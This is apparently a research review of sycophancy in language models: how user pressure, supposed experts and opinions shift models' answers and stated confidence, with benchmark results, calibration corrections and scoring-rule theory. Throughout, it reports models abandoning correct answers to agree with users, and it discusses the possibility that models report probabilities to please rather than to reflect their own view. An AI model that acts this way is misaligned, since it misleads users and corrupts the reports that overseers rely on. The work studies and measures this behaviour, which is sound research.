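User pressure is most harmful when it leads a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one and give it with more confidence. *PARROT* (Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli, 2025) found this pattern in GPT-4. It tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, with and without a claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician, that a particular wrong option was correct. With the claim, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. On average, the probability it gave the right option fell by 0.51, and the probability it gave the expert's option rose by 0.69.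 GPT-4 gave its wrong answers under pressure an average probability of 94.8%, compared with 86.9% for its right answers without pressure.

Later models were much less likely to follow the expert's wrong answer. GPT-4 chose it 80% of the time, GPT-4.1 10% and GPT-5 4%. GPT-4.1's probabilities also barely moved. The study's calibration errors are harder to use because they can't be measuring confidence against the truth. One group of GPT-4 answers has an expected calibration error of 0.002 even though all the answers were wrong, and an error that low would require almost no confidence in any of them.

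Confidence can also rise when the pressure comes after the first answer. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions from three sets, replied with a randomly chosen persuasive message, and measured confidence with the token score. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, the model had changed a right answer to a wrong one. A program that accepted the second answer whenever its score was higher would have replaced many right answers with wrong ones.

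Stated confidence did no better in their tests. Across three models and three sets of questions, the persuasive message raised its ECE in eight of the nine combinations, by about 0.11 on average. P(True) also became worse calibrated in eight of the nine, so its steadiness in Tran's test may not be typical. However, Sicilia and colleagues found that users' suggestions sometimes improved uncertainty estimates.

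For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.44 to 0.58 under user pressure, while Tran found that it fell from 0.50 to 0.38. The studies used different prompts and persuasive messages, but whether the model's confidence was initially too high or too low may matter more. If it was too high, as is usual, a loss of accuracy widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. In Tran's study, confidence started far below accuracy, so a loss of accuracy narrowed the gap. A change in ECE under pressure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which way confidence was off at the start.

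A model that resists one kind of pressure may not resist another. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 maths and reasoning questions, then followed each answer with "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!" or a request for confidence from 1 to 100. Each model responded to all three follow-ups separately, starting from the same first answer.

| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
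|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5 almost entirely ignored the supposed experts in the test by Çelebi and colleagues, but its successor, GPT-5.2, gave up 72 right answers when asked "Are you sure?" and corrected only six wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its answers when asked the same question but gave up 93 right ones when told it was wrong.

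Saadat and Nemzer scored the models' confidence before the challenge by adding the stated number when an answer was right and subtracting it when the answer was wrong. Gemini scored highest, with 13,795 points, and they took this as a sign of good calibration. But a model with Gemini's accuracy would have scored 13,800 by stating 100 every time, so the score isn't evidence that Gemini was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

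GPT-5.2 scored 8,543 points, compared with the 6,600 it would have earned by always stating 100% confidence. It could only have gained the extra points by stating lower confidence on wrong answers, which implies an average of at most 71% on those answers. Claude also beat the constant strategy, with 7,876 points against 6,200. These were the two models whose stated confidence demonstrably carried some information, but they were also the two that readily abandoned their answers when challenged, so a useful confidence number in the first reply doesn't mean the model will keep its answer after the user's next message.

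Saadat and Nemzer asked only how confident the model was in its first answer. Asking again after the challenge would have been even more informative, because users could have taken a drop in confidence as a sign that the new answer was worse.

Challenging an answer without suggesting another seems to make a model change its answer without helping it find the right one. When the user in Tran's experiment wrote only "I think that's wrong", Qwen2.5-7B changed 71 of its 119 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12 of its 81 wrong ones. Naming an answer had a clearer effect, even without criticism. Stating the right answer corrected 57 of the 81 wrong answers, and stating a wrong one made 77 of the 119 right answers wrong.

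None of the 81 wrong answers became right when the user first repeated the request, and only two had by the fifth turn. Starting a new chat corrected none. If a user suspects an error, finding the answer elsewhere and giving it to the model is far more effective than repeatedly asking whether it is sure.

Newer models still give in to users in long conversations. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of agreement bias over several turns, GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.4%. A system prompt that included rules on holding a position under pressure cut these rates to 8.2% and 24.9%.

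### The answer holds and confidence collapses

A model that keeps a right answer under pressure may still mislead the user by stating low confidence in it. After the misleading message in Tran's test, Qwen2.5-7B was right 44% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 10%. Its confidence in its right answers could therefore have averaged at most about 23%, and only if it had stated zero on every wrong answer. All of those right answers had also been right before the message, so the model had held its position. A user who had just suggested a different answer would reasonably take such low confidence as a sign that the model was about to concede.

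Some loss of confidence can be justified, because a user who disagrees is sometimes right. In the Bayesian example, confidence should fall from 80% to 63% when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. A drop in confidence becomes a problem when it is so large that the user discards a good answer.

The same low confidence can also stop a model from answering. Tran continued the conversations in which the user had asked for the answer again, and invited the model to abstain if it was not confident. The model abstained on 94% of the questions it had got wrong twice, but also on 62% of those it had got right twice.

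A model's wording can also weaken its answer, even when it gives no numerical confidence. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models responding to false claims in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba often obscure their disagreement with indirect and affirmative phrases. In a study with 300 people recruited online, the way a model phrased its disagreement was related to how well it corrected their beliefs. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) similarly criticises tests that record only whether an answer changed, because they miss cases where a model keeps its answer but apologises.

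Stating its confidence as a number may not let a model express doubt without giving in. If user pressure lowers the model's stated confidence whether or not the user has a point, the model has in effect partly given in, and a test that counts only changed answers will record this as a success.

### Confidence falls whatever the user says

Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell after all four of Tran's messages, on all six sets of questions Tran gave it. This looks like the clearest sign that stated confidence is uninformative, but it is also the result that held up least well in other models. No other model family showed it, and Microsoft's Phi-4 stated higher confidence after every message. The 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 became slightly more confident when the user agreed, as one would hope. Tran set aside the numbers from Llama-3-8B because they clustered at zero.

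Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the fall in stated confidence depended on the wording of the user's message. The message that asked for the answer again also told the model not to change it "unless you are sure you were wrong", which suggests the answer might be wrong. When the user wrote only "Again, briefly", confidence fell by just 0.01. Tran attributes the fall to the number of turns, but on these figures an extra turn alone has almost no effect. It seems more likely that the model lowers its stated confidence when a message raises the possibility of a mistake, though that wouldn't explain the fall after plain agreement.

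Some of Tran's other results were also specific to certain models. The probe's readings rose on wrong answers that the model kept, which Tran took as a sign that the probe tracked persistence rather than truth. On questions the probe had not seen in training, this rise held up clearly only in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The token score rose after a repeated question in three of four further models, but not in Mistral 7B. The disagreement among the signals did carry over to other models, as did the finding that answers change mainly when the user names an answer.

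Tran also predicted, before collecting any data, that stated confidence would rise under misleading pressure, but it fell. Tran found most of the patterns by looking through the results after that prediction failed, so they need to be confirmed in new experiments.

Harshavardhan (2026) tested whether confidence drifts without user pressure in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*. He asked three recent models to elaborate on their answers over five turns, using neutral requests such as "Can you explain your reasoning step by step?" On factual questions, average stated confidence did not change in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. On open-ended questions, Claude's fell by 9.4 points, GPT-5.2's rose by 2.6 and Gemini's hardly changed.

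The experiment used only five questions of each type per model, so the open-ended results could depend on one or two questions. Its calibration results are also hard to believe, because Gemini's ECE appeared to improve from 0.327 to 0.005 when the same questions were repeated in separate conversations, although nothing could carry over from one to the next. The factual result is still reassuring, because the models began at 98–100% and had plenty of room to fall. It suggests that a long conversation alone does not lower stated confidence in current models, at least on easy facts.

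Confidence can also fail to rise when it should. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, gave models a series of helpful clues about a city or an everyday object and asked them to guess its identity after each one. They measured the trend in confidence on a scale where 1 means it rose at every step and 0 means it had no overall direction. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence scored −0.07 on cities and −0.06 on objects. It was high, and far above the model's accuracy, whether the model had one clue or several.

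Asking the model to reason before stating its confidence raised these scores to 0.38 and 0.47, but its stated confidence remained far too high. For cities, a more specific question worked better. The researchers asked the model whether the clues so far were enough to show that the guess was the only possible answer, then measured the probability of "yes". This method scored 0.69. It also separated real information from filler better when the researchers replaced some clues with empty exchanges, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes". Like P(True), though, it requires access to token probabilities.

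### Correcting confidence at each turn

If pressure changes the relationship between confidence and accuracy, a correction fitted to first answers won't suit later ones. Averaging over whole conversations can hide this change. Suppose a model always states 70% confidence, but is right 90% of the time before a challenge and 50% of the time after it. With equal numbers of answers before and after, its overall accuracy is 70% and its overall expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though its confidence is 20 points too low before the challenge and 20 points too high after it. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore calculate ECE separately at each turn, a measure they call ECE@T.

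They also trained a correction, MTCal, to reduce it. For each turn *t*, they sort the model's answers into groups by token score and work out the accuracy of each group. A small network then reads the model's activations and learns to output a confidence *c* close to that accuracy, by minimising the average of

$$(\text{accuracy of the answer's group at turn } t - c)^2$$

MTCal corrects the token score separately for each turn, without changing the language model. After a persuasive message, the ECE of the uncorrected score ranged from 0.15 to 0.50 across the nine combinations of model and question set. With MTCal, it was below 0.10 in all nine. A version of the correction that pooled all turns did much worse for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, with an ECE of 0.21 after the persuasive message, compared with 0.02 for MTCal.

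Much of this gain may come from correcting the overall level of confidence. For Llama on trivia, the Brier score improved only from 0.222 to 0.200, which suggests that MTCal was not dramatically better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The persuasive messages in training and testing came from the same list, so the correction could fail against other kinds of pressure. MTCal worked almost as well on new sets of questions, but it requires access to the model's activations and a supply of graded conversations.

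Zhang, Li and colleagues then used the corrected confidence to choose the model's words. Their method, ConfChat, raises the scores of candidate words that MTCal rates as more reliable. It also brings back candidates from the first turn so that the model can still choose its original answer over the one the user is pushing. With ConfChat, Llama's accuracy stayed fairly stable over several rounds of persuasion.

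One of the methods they compared with ConfChat is closer to a confidence request. It adds a confidence score to each of the model's replies, which the model can read before it responds to the next challenge. This protected accuracy better than a reminder to be careful about user feedback, but less well than ConfChat. A confidence score in the conversation can therefore help a model hold its position, but here a separate procedure supplied the score. The models that Huang and colleagues tested wrote their own scores, with no consistent benefit, so the source of the score may matter.

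## Using probabilities to detect and correct agreement

Researchers can also use probabilities to measure agreement bias directly. They compare how likely a model considers a claim before and after a user gives an opinion on it. This detects shifts that a count of changed answers would miss, such as a fall from 90% to 55%, and it works on questions with no agreed answer. But a shift isn't necessarily a fault, because a user's opinion can be evidence.

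### How far an opinion should move a probability

Suppose a model gives claim A a probability of 0.70, and a user who is right 60% of the time says that A is false. The user would say this 40% of the time if A were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Bayes' rule, applied as it was to the adviser of known accuracy, then gives

$$P(A \mid \text{user says A is false}) = \frac{0.40 \times 0.70}{0.40 \times 0.70 + 0.60 \times 0.30} \approx 0.61$$

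The probability should fall by about nine points. A fall to 0.30 would be too large, because it would make sense only if the user were right about 84% of the time.

The rule is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), written logit(*p*). On this scale, an opinion adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever the starting probability:

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{after}}) = \text{logit}(p_{\text{before}}) + \log\frac{0.40}{0.60}$$

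The last term is about −0.41. A fall from 0.70 to 0.30 is a shift of −1.69 in log-odds, so the model would give the opinion about four times its proper weight.

A user's opinion is evidence only if the user would have been less likely to express it if the facts were different. For example, if a seller would praise a car whatever its condition, the buyer learns nothing about its condition from the praise.

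Models seem to treat opinions partly as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, questions they could answer correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated track record improved. However, a claim from the user swayed them more than the same claim from a neutral third party when neither gave a reason, which is hard to justify.

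The same study shows that a small shift isn't always good, because a model can score well on a test of agreement bias by resisting correction. In a further test, half the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and the suggested answer was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time. Prompts that told models not to defer to users also made them less likely to accept reliable corrections.

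### BASIL and the model's own probabilities

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate agreement bias from reasonable updating without needing to know the right answers. The method relies on stated probabilities. In one task, a model reads part of a negotiation and says how likely the two sides are to reach a deal (*X*). It then considers a piece of evidence (*E*), such as both speakers being willing to compromise. It states how likely this evidence would be if a deal were coming and if it were not, and how likely a deal is given the evidence. The first three numbers determine what the last one should be:

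$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \text{not } X)\,(1 - P(X))}$$

The gap between this figure and the probability the model actually states is its Bayesian error.

The researchers then asked for the last probability again under two kinds of social influence. In one version, a person with a common first name believed that *X* would happen. In the other, the user believed it. The difference between the two, in log-odds, is the part of the shift that depends on the opinion being the user's:

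$$\text{user effect} = \text{logit}(p_{\text{user}}) - \text{logit}(p_{\text{third party}})$$

The table gives average shifts over three tasks: forecasting conversations, judging whether actions are moral, and judging whether they are acceptable in a given country.

| Model | Shift when a third party holds the opinion | Further shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
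| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A shift of 1.16 would take a probability from 50% to 76%, while one of 0.08 would take it only to 52%. GPT-4o-mini's total shift was 0.40, but most of it also appeared when a stranger held the opinion. Without this third-party comparison, the whole shift would have been counted as agreement bias.

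This comparison assumes that the user and a randomly named stranger are equally well informed. The Bayesian error treats the user's opinion as uninformative, because the calculation of *P*\* includes the evidence *E* but leaves out the opinion. Neither measure can be used to determine how much the model should change its probability in response to a user who is right 60% of the time.

The models were also inconsistent before anyone gave an opinion. Their typical Bayesian error ranged from 0.20 to 0.45, and adding the user's opinion raised the average across the six models only from about 0.30 to 0.31. Atwell and colleagues found that the opinion increased the error when a model had already moved too far towards *X*, and usually reduced it when the model had not moved far enough. This pattern is mostly arithmetic, since they looked at cases where the opinion pushed the probability further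 towards *X*, which must increase the error if the probability is already too high.

### What BASIL's corrections achieve

The first correction adjusts the stated probabilities after the fact. Atwell and colleagues used questions with known outcomes to convert each stated prior, *P*(*X*), into a better calibrated one. They then multiplied the odds of the later probability by the same factor:

$$\text{corrected odds}(X \mid E) = \text{stated odds}(X \mid E) \times \frac{\text{corrected odds}(X)}{\text{stated odds}(X)}$$

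For example, if a stated prior of 80% should have been 60%, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1.5:1. A later probability of 90% then becomes 77%. Correcting only the priors made the Bayesian error worse, while correcting both the priors and the later probabilities reduced it.

However, this correction can't remove agreement bias. It multiplies the odds by the same factor whether the opinion comes from the user, a third party or nobody, so the factor cancels out of the user effect. The published results are consistent with this: GPT-4o-mini's user effect was 0.075 both before and after the correction. The factor also cancels out of the comparison between the stated probability and *P*\*, so the model is as inconsistent in log-odds as before. The error falls because it is measured in ordinary probabilities, where the same log-odds gap is smaller near 0 or 1. For example, adding one unit of log-odds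 raises 50% to 73%, but raises 90% only to 96%.

The other two corrections retrained Llama 3.2 1B. BayesSFT trained it to repeat its most consistent no-opinion probabilities in all three conditions. BayesDPO showed it pairs of candidate probabilities and rewarded the one closer to *P*\*. Both reduced the Bayesian error. The user effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with BayesSFT and to 0.41 with BayesDPO.

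After BayesSFT, the model followed third parties almost as much as users, which makes the result less impressive. Its shift towards a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. When the researchers took one probability per question, BayesSFT reduced the total shift from the no-opinion answer only from 1.16 to 0.78, and when they sampled five, the total shift rose from 0.51 to 0.77. BayesDPO reduced the total shift under both methods, to 0.70 with one probability and 0.34 with five. This is encouraging, but the model is very small by current standards, and training towards a target that ignores the user's opinion could also teach a model to ignore users who are right.

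### Deference in ordinary replies

Users seldom ask for a probability, and the number a model states may not match the confidence its ordinary replies convey. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) therefore measured how strongly a reader would think an ordinary reply supports a claim. They wrote 349 claims on subjects such as nutrition, history and politics, and had two language models write about 32 user messages for each claim, ranging from sceptical to convinced.

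The same two models then judged each message and each reply separately. They estimated what someone who sincerely wrote that text would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim were true. A price of 80 cents means a probability of 0.8. For each claim, the researchers fitted a line relating the belief expressed in the reply, *c*, to the belief expressed in the user's message, *v*:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(v) + \text{error}$$

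The Pander Score is the average slope *β* across claims, weighted by the number of usable messages and multiplied by 100. At a score of 20, the belief the model conveys shifts a fifth as far as the belief the user expresses. If one user's message expresses a belief of 20% and another's expresses 80%, a model that conveyed 50% to the first user would convey about 64% to the second.

The researchers removed messages that contained new evidence and chose claims on which one user's opinion should be very weak evidence for a well-informed model. They scored task requests separately from ordinary conversation and kept only the requests where the truth of the claim mattered. The results are for August 2026.

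| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models in the study deferred more when the user gave them a task. In one example, a user asked for a sign with an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated the figure, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one. Testing a model only by discussing a claim with it could therefore miss much of its agreement bias.

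The rankings held up when the researchers changed the judges, but the sizes of the scores changed. Used alone, one judge gave instruction scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other, so a score of 34 doesn't necessarily mean that a model moves exactly a third as far as its user. The judges' readings of replies correlated reasonably well with human raters' readings (0.77).

### Opposite nudges and token scores

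Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoided both stated probabilities and judges by adding opposite nudges to the same question. One version of a debate question might end "It is certainly the case" and the other "It is certainly not the case". The model had to reply with a single word. For yes/no questions, the score is

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{nudge towards yes}) + \tau}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{nudge towards no}) + \tau}$$

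Here *P* is the share of questions to which the model answers yes, not its stated confidence or a token probability. The constant *τ*, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero. If a model says yes to 60% of questions when nudged towards yes and 30% when nudged towards no, its score is 0.30. A score of zero means the direction of the nudge made no overall difference.

Six models mostly had positive scores on 500 moral dilemmas, 500 comparisons between two answers, and 500 debate questions. On the moral dilemmas, the average was 0.52 for Mistral Large 3 and 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nudging Mistral towards a verdict made it about 3.3 times as likely to give that verdict as nudging it away, compared with about 1.3 times for Claude Sonnet. More certain wording usually increased the effect, especially in commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A". On debate questions, however,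 some of the most certain nudges pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 towards the opposite answer.

The ratio makes some scores hard to interpret. Mistral's highest score, 5.97, is equivalent to a nearly millionfold effect and comes from a case where the model chose answer A about 93% of the time under one nudge and never under the other. If *τ* had been 0.01, the score would have been about 2. The score also depends on which answer is counted. A fall in yes answers from 99% to 90% gives a score of 0.04, while the same change counted as a rise in no answers, from 1% to 10%, gives a score of 1.

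Bhalla and Gligorić also tried to reduce the effect. Telling the models not to be sycophantic was unreliable and increased the effect in Llama 4 Scout. A prompt with ten worked examples did better. It had the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and if it ignored the suggestion. On debate questions with the most certain nudges, this prompt cut the average score from about 0.54 to 0.01 in Mistral and from 0.66 to 0.06 in Llama. Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37, and Claude Haiku remained at about −0.37.

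Claude Sonnet still responded to factual evidence with this prompt in a check on 100 questions. That makes the method more promising than the instructions that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested, which also weakened useful updating. But the check covered only one model and used written arguments instead of unsupported statements from a reliable source, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

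For models whose internal scores are available, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, measured the shift from token probabilities. They took the raw score *ℓ* of the answer that agrees with the user, subtracted the score of the answer that doesn't, and compared the result with and without the opinion:

$$\text{belief push} = (\ell_{\text{agree}} - \ell_{\text{disagree}})_{\text{with opinion}} - (\ell_{\text{agree}} - \ell_{\text{disagree}})_{\text{without}}$$

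This measure is the token version of BASIL's total shift, because a difference in raw scores equals the log-odds between the two answers. Hassani and colleagues removed up to 90% of the push in three open models by adjusting activations only where they carried a trace of the user's opinion, but scores on a general knowledge test fell. They aimed for a push of zero, which again assumes that the user's opinion has no value as evidence.

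### Adjusting confidence for what the user said

Another approach is to attach a suitable probability to the answer, even if it follows the user. Sicilia and colleagues (preprint 2024, published 2025) were the first to study how agreement bias affects these estimates. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy by 21 to 45 points in the conversation forecasts described earlier and by 7 to 20 points in question answering.

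They started with a signal *Z*, either the model's stated rating or the logarithm of its token probability, and converted it into a probability *p* that the answer was right. The conversion, known as Platt scaling, fits two numbers to answers that have already been graded:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \alpha Z + \beta$$

These estimates did not get worse when users made wrong suggestions in the forecasting task. The Brier score for estimates based on token probability improved from 0.286 to 0.186. Sicilia and colleagues take this as a sign that uncertainty estimates are robust and could help users notice agreement bias.

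The improvement is misleading, as the researchers partly explain. Someone who always gives a model's average accuracy *a* as the probability that its answer is right gets a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). The four models averaged 56% without a suggestion and 20% with a wrong one, so this strategy's score would improve from 0.25 to 0.16 only because the answers became mostly wrong and therefore easier to predict. The fitted estimates did worse than this constant in both conditions, so they offered little help in choosing which answers to trust. The researchers also refitted the conversion each time they changed how often users were right, which a chatbot in ordinary use could not do.

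Their correction, SyRoUP, adjusts the conversion for what the user said and how surely. It distinguishes four cases: no suggestion, a suggestion with no stated confidence, one from a user who is "about 20% sure", and one from a user who is "about 80% sure". Each case *u* gets its own adjustments to the slope and the starting level:

$$\text{logit}(p) = (\alpha + \delta_u)Z + (\beta + \gamma_u)$$

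This resembles the separate correction for each turn described earlier, but it depends on what the user says rather than on the turn. The answer itself stays the same.

The table shows how much of the variation in correctness the estimates explained in conversation forecasting. A value of zero means the estimates were no better than always stating the average accuracy.

| Signal | How well users judged themselves | Ordinary conversion | SyRoUP |
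|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Well | −0.6% | 5.0% |
| Token probability | Badly | −0.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated confidence | Well | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Stated confidence | Badly | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The users who judged themselves well were right 20% of the time when 20% sure and 80% of the time when 80% sure, while those who judged themselves badly were right half the time in both cases. SyRoUP helped with the first group, probably because a model that copies its user tends to be right when the user is, so the user's confidence predicts the model's accuracy. With the second group, the user's confidence didn't predict accuracy and the benefit disappeared. For stated confidence, SyRoUP did slightly worse than the ordinary conversion. The correction is weakest for the people most at risk from an agreeable model, who are often sure and wrong.

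### Whether readers notice

Sicilia and colleagues also tested whether seeing a confidence score helps people resist an answer that a user has influenced. Six graduate students each read 20 explanations by Qwen2 72B and imagined that they disagreed with its forecast. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to change their minds. Half of the explanations came from conversations in which a user had suggested a wrong answer, but the students didn't know this.

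The students found the influenced explanations 0.39 points more convincing than the others without a confidence score, and 0.21 points less convincing with one. This pattern would fit the idea that stated confidence warns readers, but neither difference was statistically significant, and 120 ratings are too few to settle the question. Only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned the user's suggestion, so reading them gave little warning of its influence.

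### When the probability is itself meant to please

All of these methods measure what a model writes or how likely it is to write it. If the model produces the probability to please the user, the shift measures a change in the report and perhaps no change in belief. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes this possibility with a simple model of agreement, in which a response either reports the model's own view or repeats the user's, whatever the model's own view is. Call the chance of repeating the user's view *λ*. If a model would say that A is true in 70% of repeated samples, and a user says that A is false, then

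$$\text{share saying A is true} = (1 - \lambda) \times 0.70$$

At *λ* = 0.57, the share falls to 0.30, the same excessive fall as in the first example, but the model's own view hasn't changed. Bayes' rule can show that the response is too large, but not whether the model's own view has changed. BASIL's consistency check has the same weakness, because a model's stated probabilities could fit together perfectly even if none of them reflected its own view.

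Shapira, Cheng and Orgad looked for signs that models agree with users to please them. They told models either that the user would read the answer and might respond, or that only an independent fact-checker would see it. The user's wrong claim affected the answers about equally in both cases, which is evidence against the idea that models hide a separate view from the user.

But the result doesn't rule out a habit of repeating users' views regardless of who is reading. If training has rewarded agreement often enough, a model may agree even when told that nobody will be pleased by it. The remedy depends on the cause. A model that gives users' opinions too much weight has to learn how reliable they are, but if it already has a better estimate than the one it reports, it needs an incentive to report that estimate instead.

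## Scoring rules and what they teach about asking for beliefs

Proper scoring rules give a forecaster an incentive to report the estimate they actually hold. In weather forecasting, for example, one dry day doesn't prove that a 60% chance of rain was wrong, so an employer who wants honest forecasts has to pay for them in a way that rewards honesty on average. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes how the idea spread through meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s, when the statistician Leonard Savage also made it a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

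### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster thinks an answer has a probability *p* of being right but reports *q*. The Brier penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong, so the forecaster expects a penalty of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Multiplying out the left side gives *p* − 2*pq* + *q*², and adding and subtracting *p*² then gives the right side. The term *p*(1 − *p*) doesn't depend on the report, and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so an honest report has the lowest expected penalty. A dishonest report increases the expected penalty by (*q* − *p*)².

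The logarithmic score pays ln *q* if the answer is right and ln(1 − *q*) if it is wrong. These are negative numbers, and higher is better. The expected score changes with the report at the rate

$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q} = \frac{p-q}{q(1-q)}$$

This is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when it is above, so the expected score again peaks at the honest report.

The two rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The penalty for a wrong answer at 99% confidence is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 100% confidence, it is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the logarithmic score. This makes the logarithmic score awkward to use with language models that often state 100%, because a single mistake at that level would make a model's average score infinitely bad.

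A linear score looks just as reasonable. It pays *q* if the answer is right and 1 − *q* if it is wrong, so a forecaster earns the probability they gave to whatever turned out to be true. The expected score is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)q$$

If *p* is above one half, this rises with *q*, so the best report is always 100%. If *p* is below one half, the best report is 0%. The table shows what a forecaster who is 60% sure should expect from different reports.

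| Reported confidence | Brier penalty (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Linear score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | −0.67 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.25 | −0.70 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −0.98 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.40 | minus infinity | 0.60 |

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against the linear score despite its intuitive appeal, because it encourages forecasters to exaggerate the probability of whatever they think most likely. Grading confidence by its average distance from the outcome has the same problem, since that distance is one minus the linear score.

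Gneiting and Raftery also give a rigorous version of a result by McCarthy and Savage that describes all proper scoring rules for a finite set of outcomes. For a yes/no event, take any curve *G* that bends upwards like a bowl. If a forecaster who believes *p* reports *q*, the expected score is

$$G(q) + (p-q)\,G'(q)$$

This expected score is the height, at *p*, of the straight line that touches the curve at *q*. Because the curve is bowl-shaped, the line lies below it everywhere except at *q*, so the forecaster does best by reporting *p*. The Brier score comes from the curve −*p*(1 − *p*). A steeper bowl gives a rule that penalizes the same exaggeration more heavily.

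### When sounding sure also pays

These proofs assume that the forecaster gains only from the score. Suppose the forecaster also gains from sounding sure, and the total payoff is minus the squared error plus *λ* times the reported probability. The expected payoff is then

$$-(q-p)^2 - p(1-p) + \lambda q$$

Setting its slope, −2(*q* − *p*) + *λ*, to zero gives the best report:

$$q = p + \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

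With *p* = 0.60 and *λ* = 0.2, the best report is 0.70. Compared with the honest report of 0.60, it increases the expected squared error by 0.01 but also increases the reward for confidence by 0.02.

Even a small bonus causes exaggeration because the Brier score barely changes near the honest report. Exaggerating by 10 points worsens the expected score by only 0.01, and by 1 point only 0.0001. With *λ* = 0.2, any exaggeration of less than 20 points scores better than honesty once the bonus is included. Weighting accuracy five times as heavily would reduce the best exaggeration from 10 points to 2, but no finite weight would eliminate it.

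If everyone exaggerated by 10 points, a reader could subtract 10. That correction fails near the top of the scale, where a forecaster who is 90% sure and one who is 99% sure would both report 100%. Tuned models' stated confidence also bunches near the top, though a payoff that rewards exaggeration is only one possible explanation.

Approval causes a worse distortion if it depends on what the user thinks. Suppose a forecaster earns a bonus of 0.2 per unit of stated confidence when the answer agrees with the user, and an equal penalty when it doesn't. A forecaster who is 60% sure would report 70% to a user who agrees and 50% to one who disagrees. This can also reverse the ranking of answers. The forecaster would report 55% for an answer with a 65% chance of being right if the user objected to it, but 60% for an answer with a 50% chance if the user liked it. No fixed correction can undo this,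 because the reader would have to know how each user's opinion had affected the number.

Training on approval probably includes some payoff of this kind, as Leng and colleagues' tests of reward models suggest, but the payoff is unlikely to be linear. The reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* scored plain statements highest, so approval may push a model towards making plain statements more than towards giving the highest possible confidence number.

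A bonus for agreeing can also change the answer itself, and a scoring rule for confidence does little to prevent this. Suppose a model gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and the user's answer, B, a 30% chance. Reporting A at 70% confidence has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and so does reporting B at 30%. Because the expected Brier score is the same for both, even a tiny reward for agreement would lead the model to choose the user's answer while still reporting its confidence honestly.

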